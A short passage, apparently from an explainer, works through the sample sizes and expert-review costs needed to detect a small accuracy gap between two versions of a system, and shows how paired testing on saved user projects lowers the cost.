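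Small improvements are also expensive to confirm. If one version is right on 70% of tasks and the other on 67%, the company would need about 3,750 checks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first expert checks alone would cost about $625,000. The company could reduce the cost by saving a copy of each sampled user's project and having both versions attempt the same task. If one version is right and the other is wrong on 15% of tasks, whichever version that is, about 1,300 tasks would be enough, and checking both versions' work would cost about $217,000.
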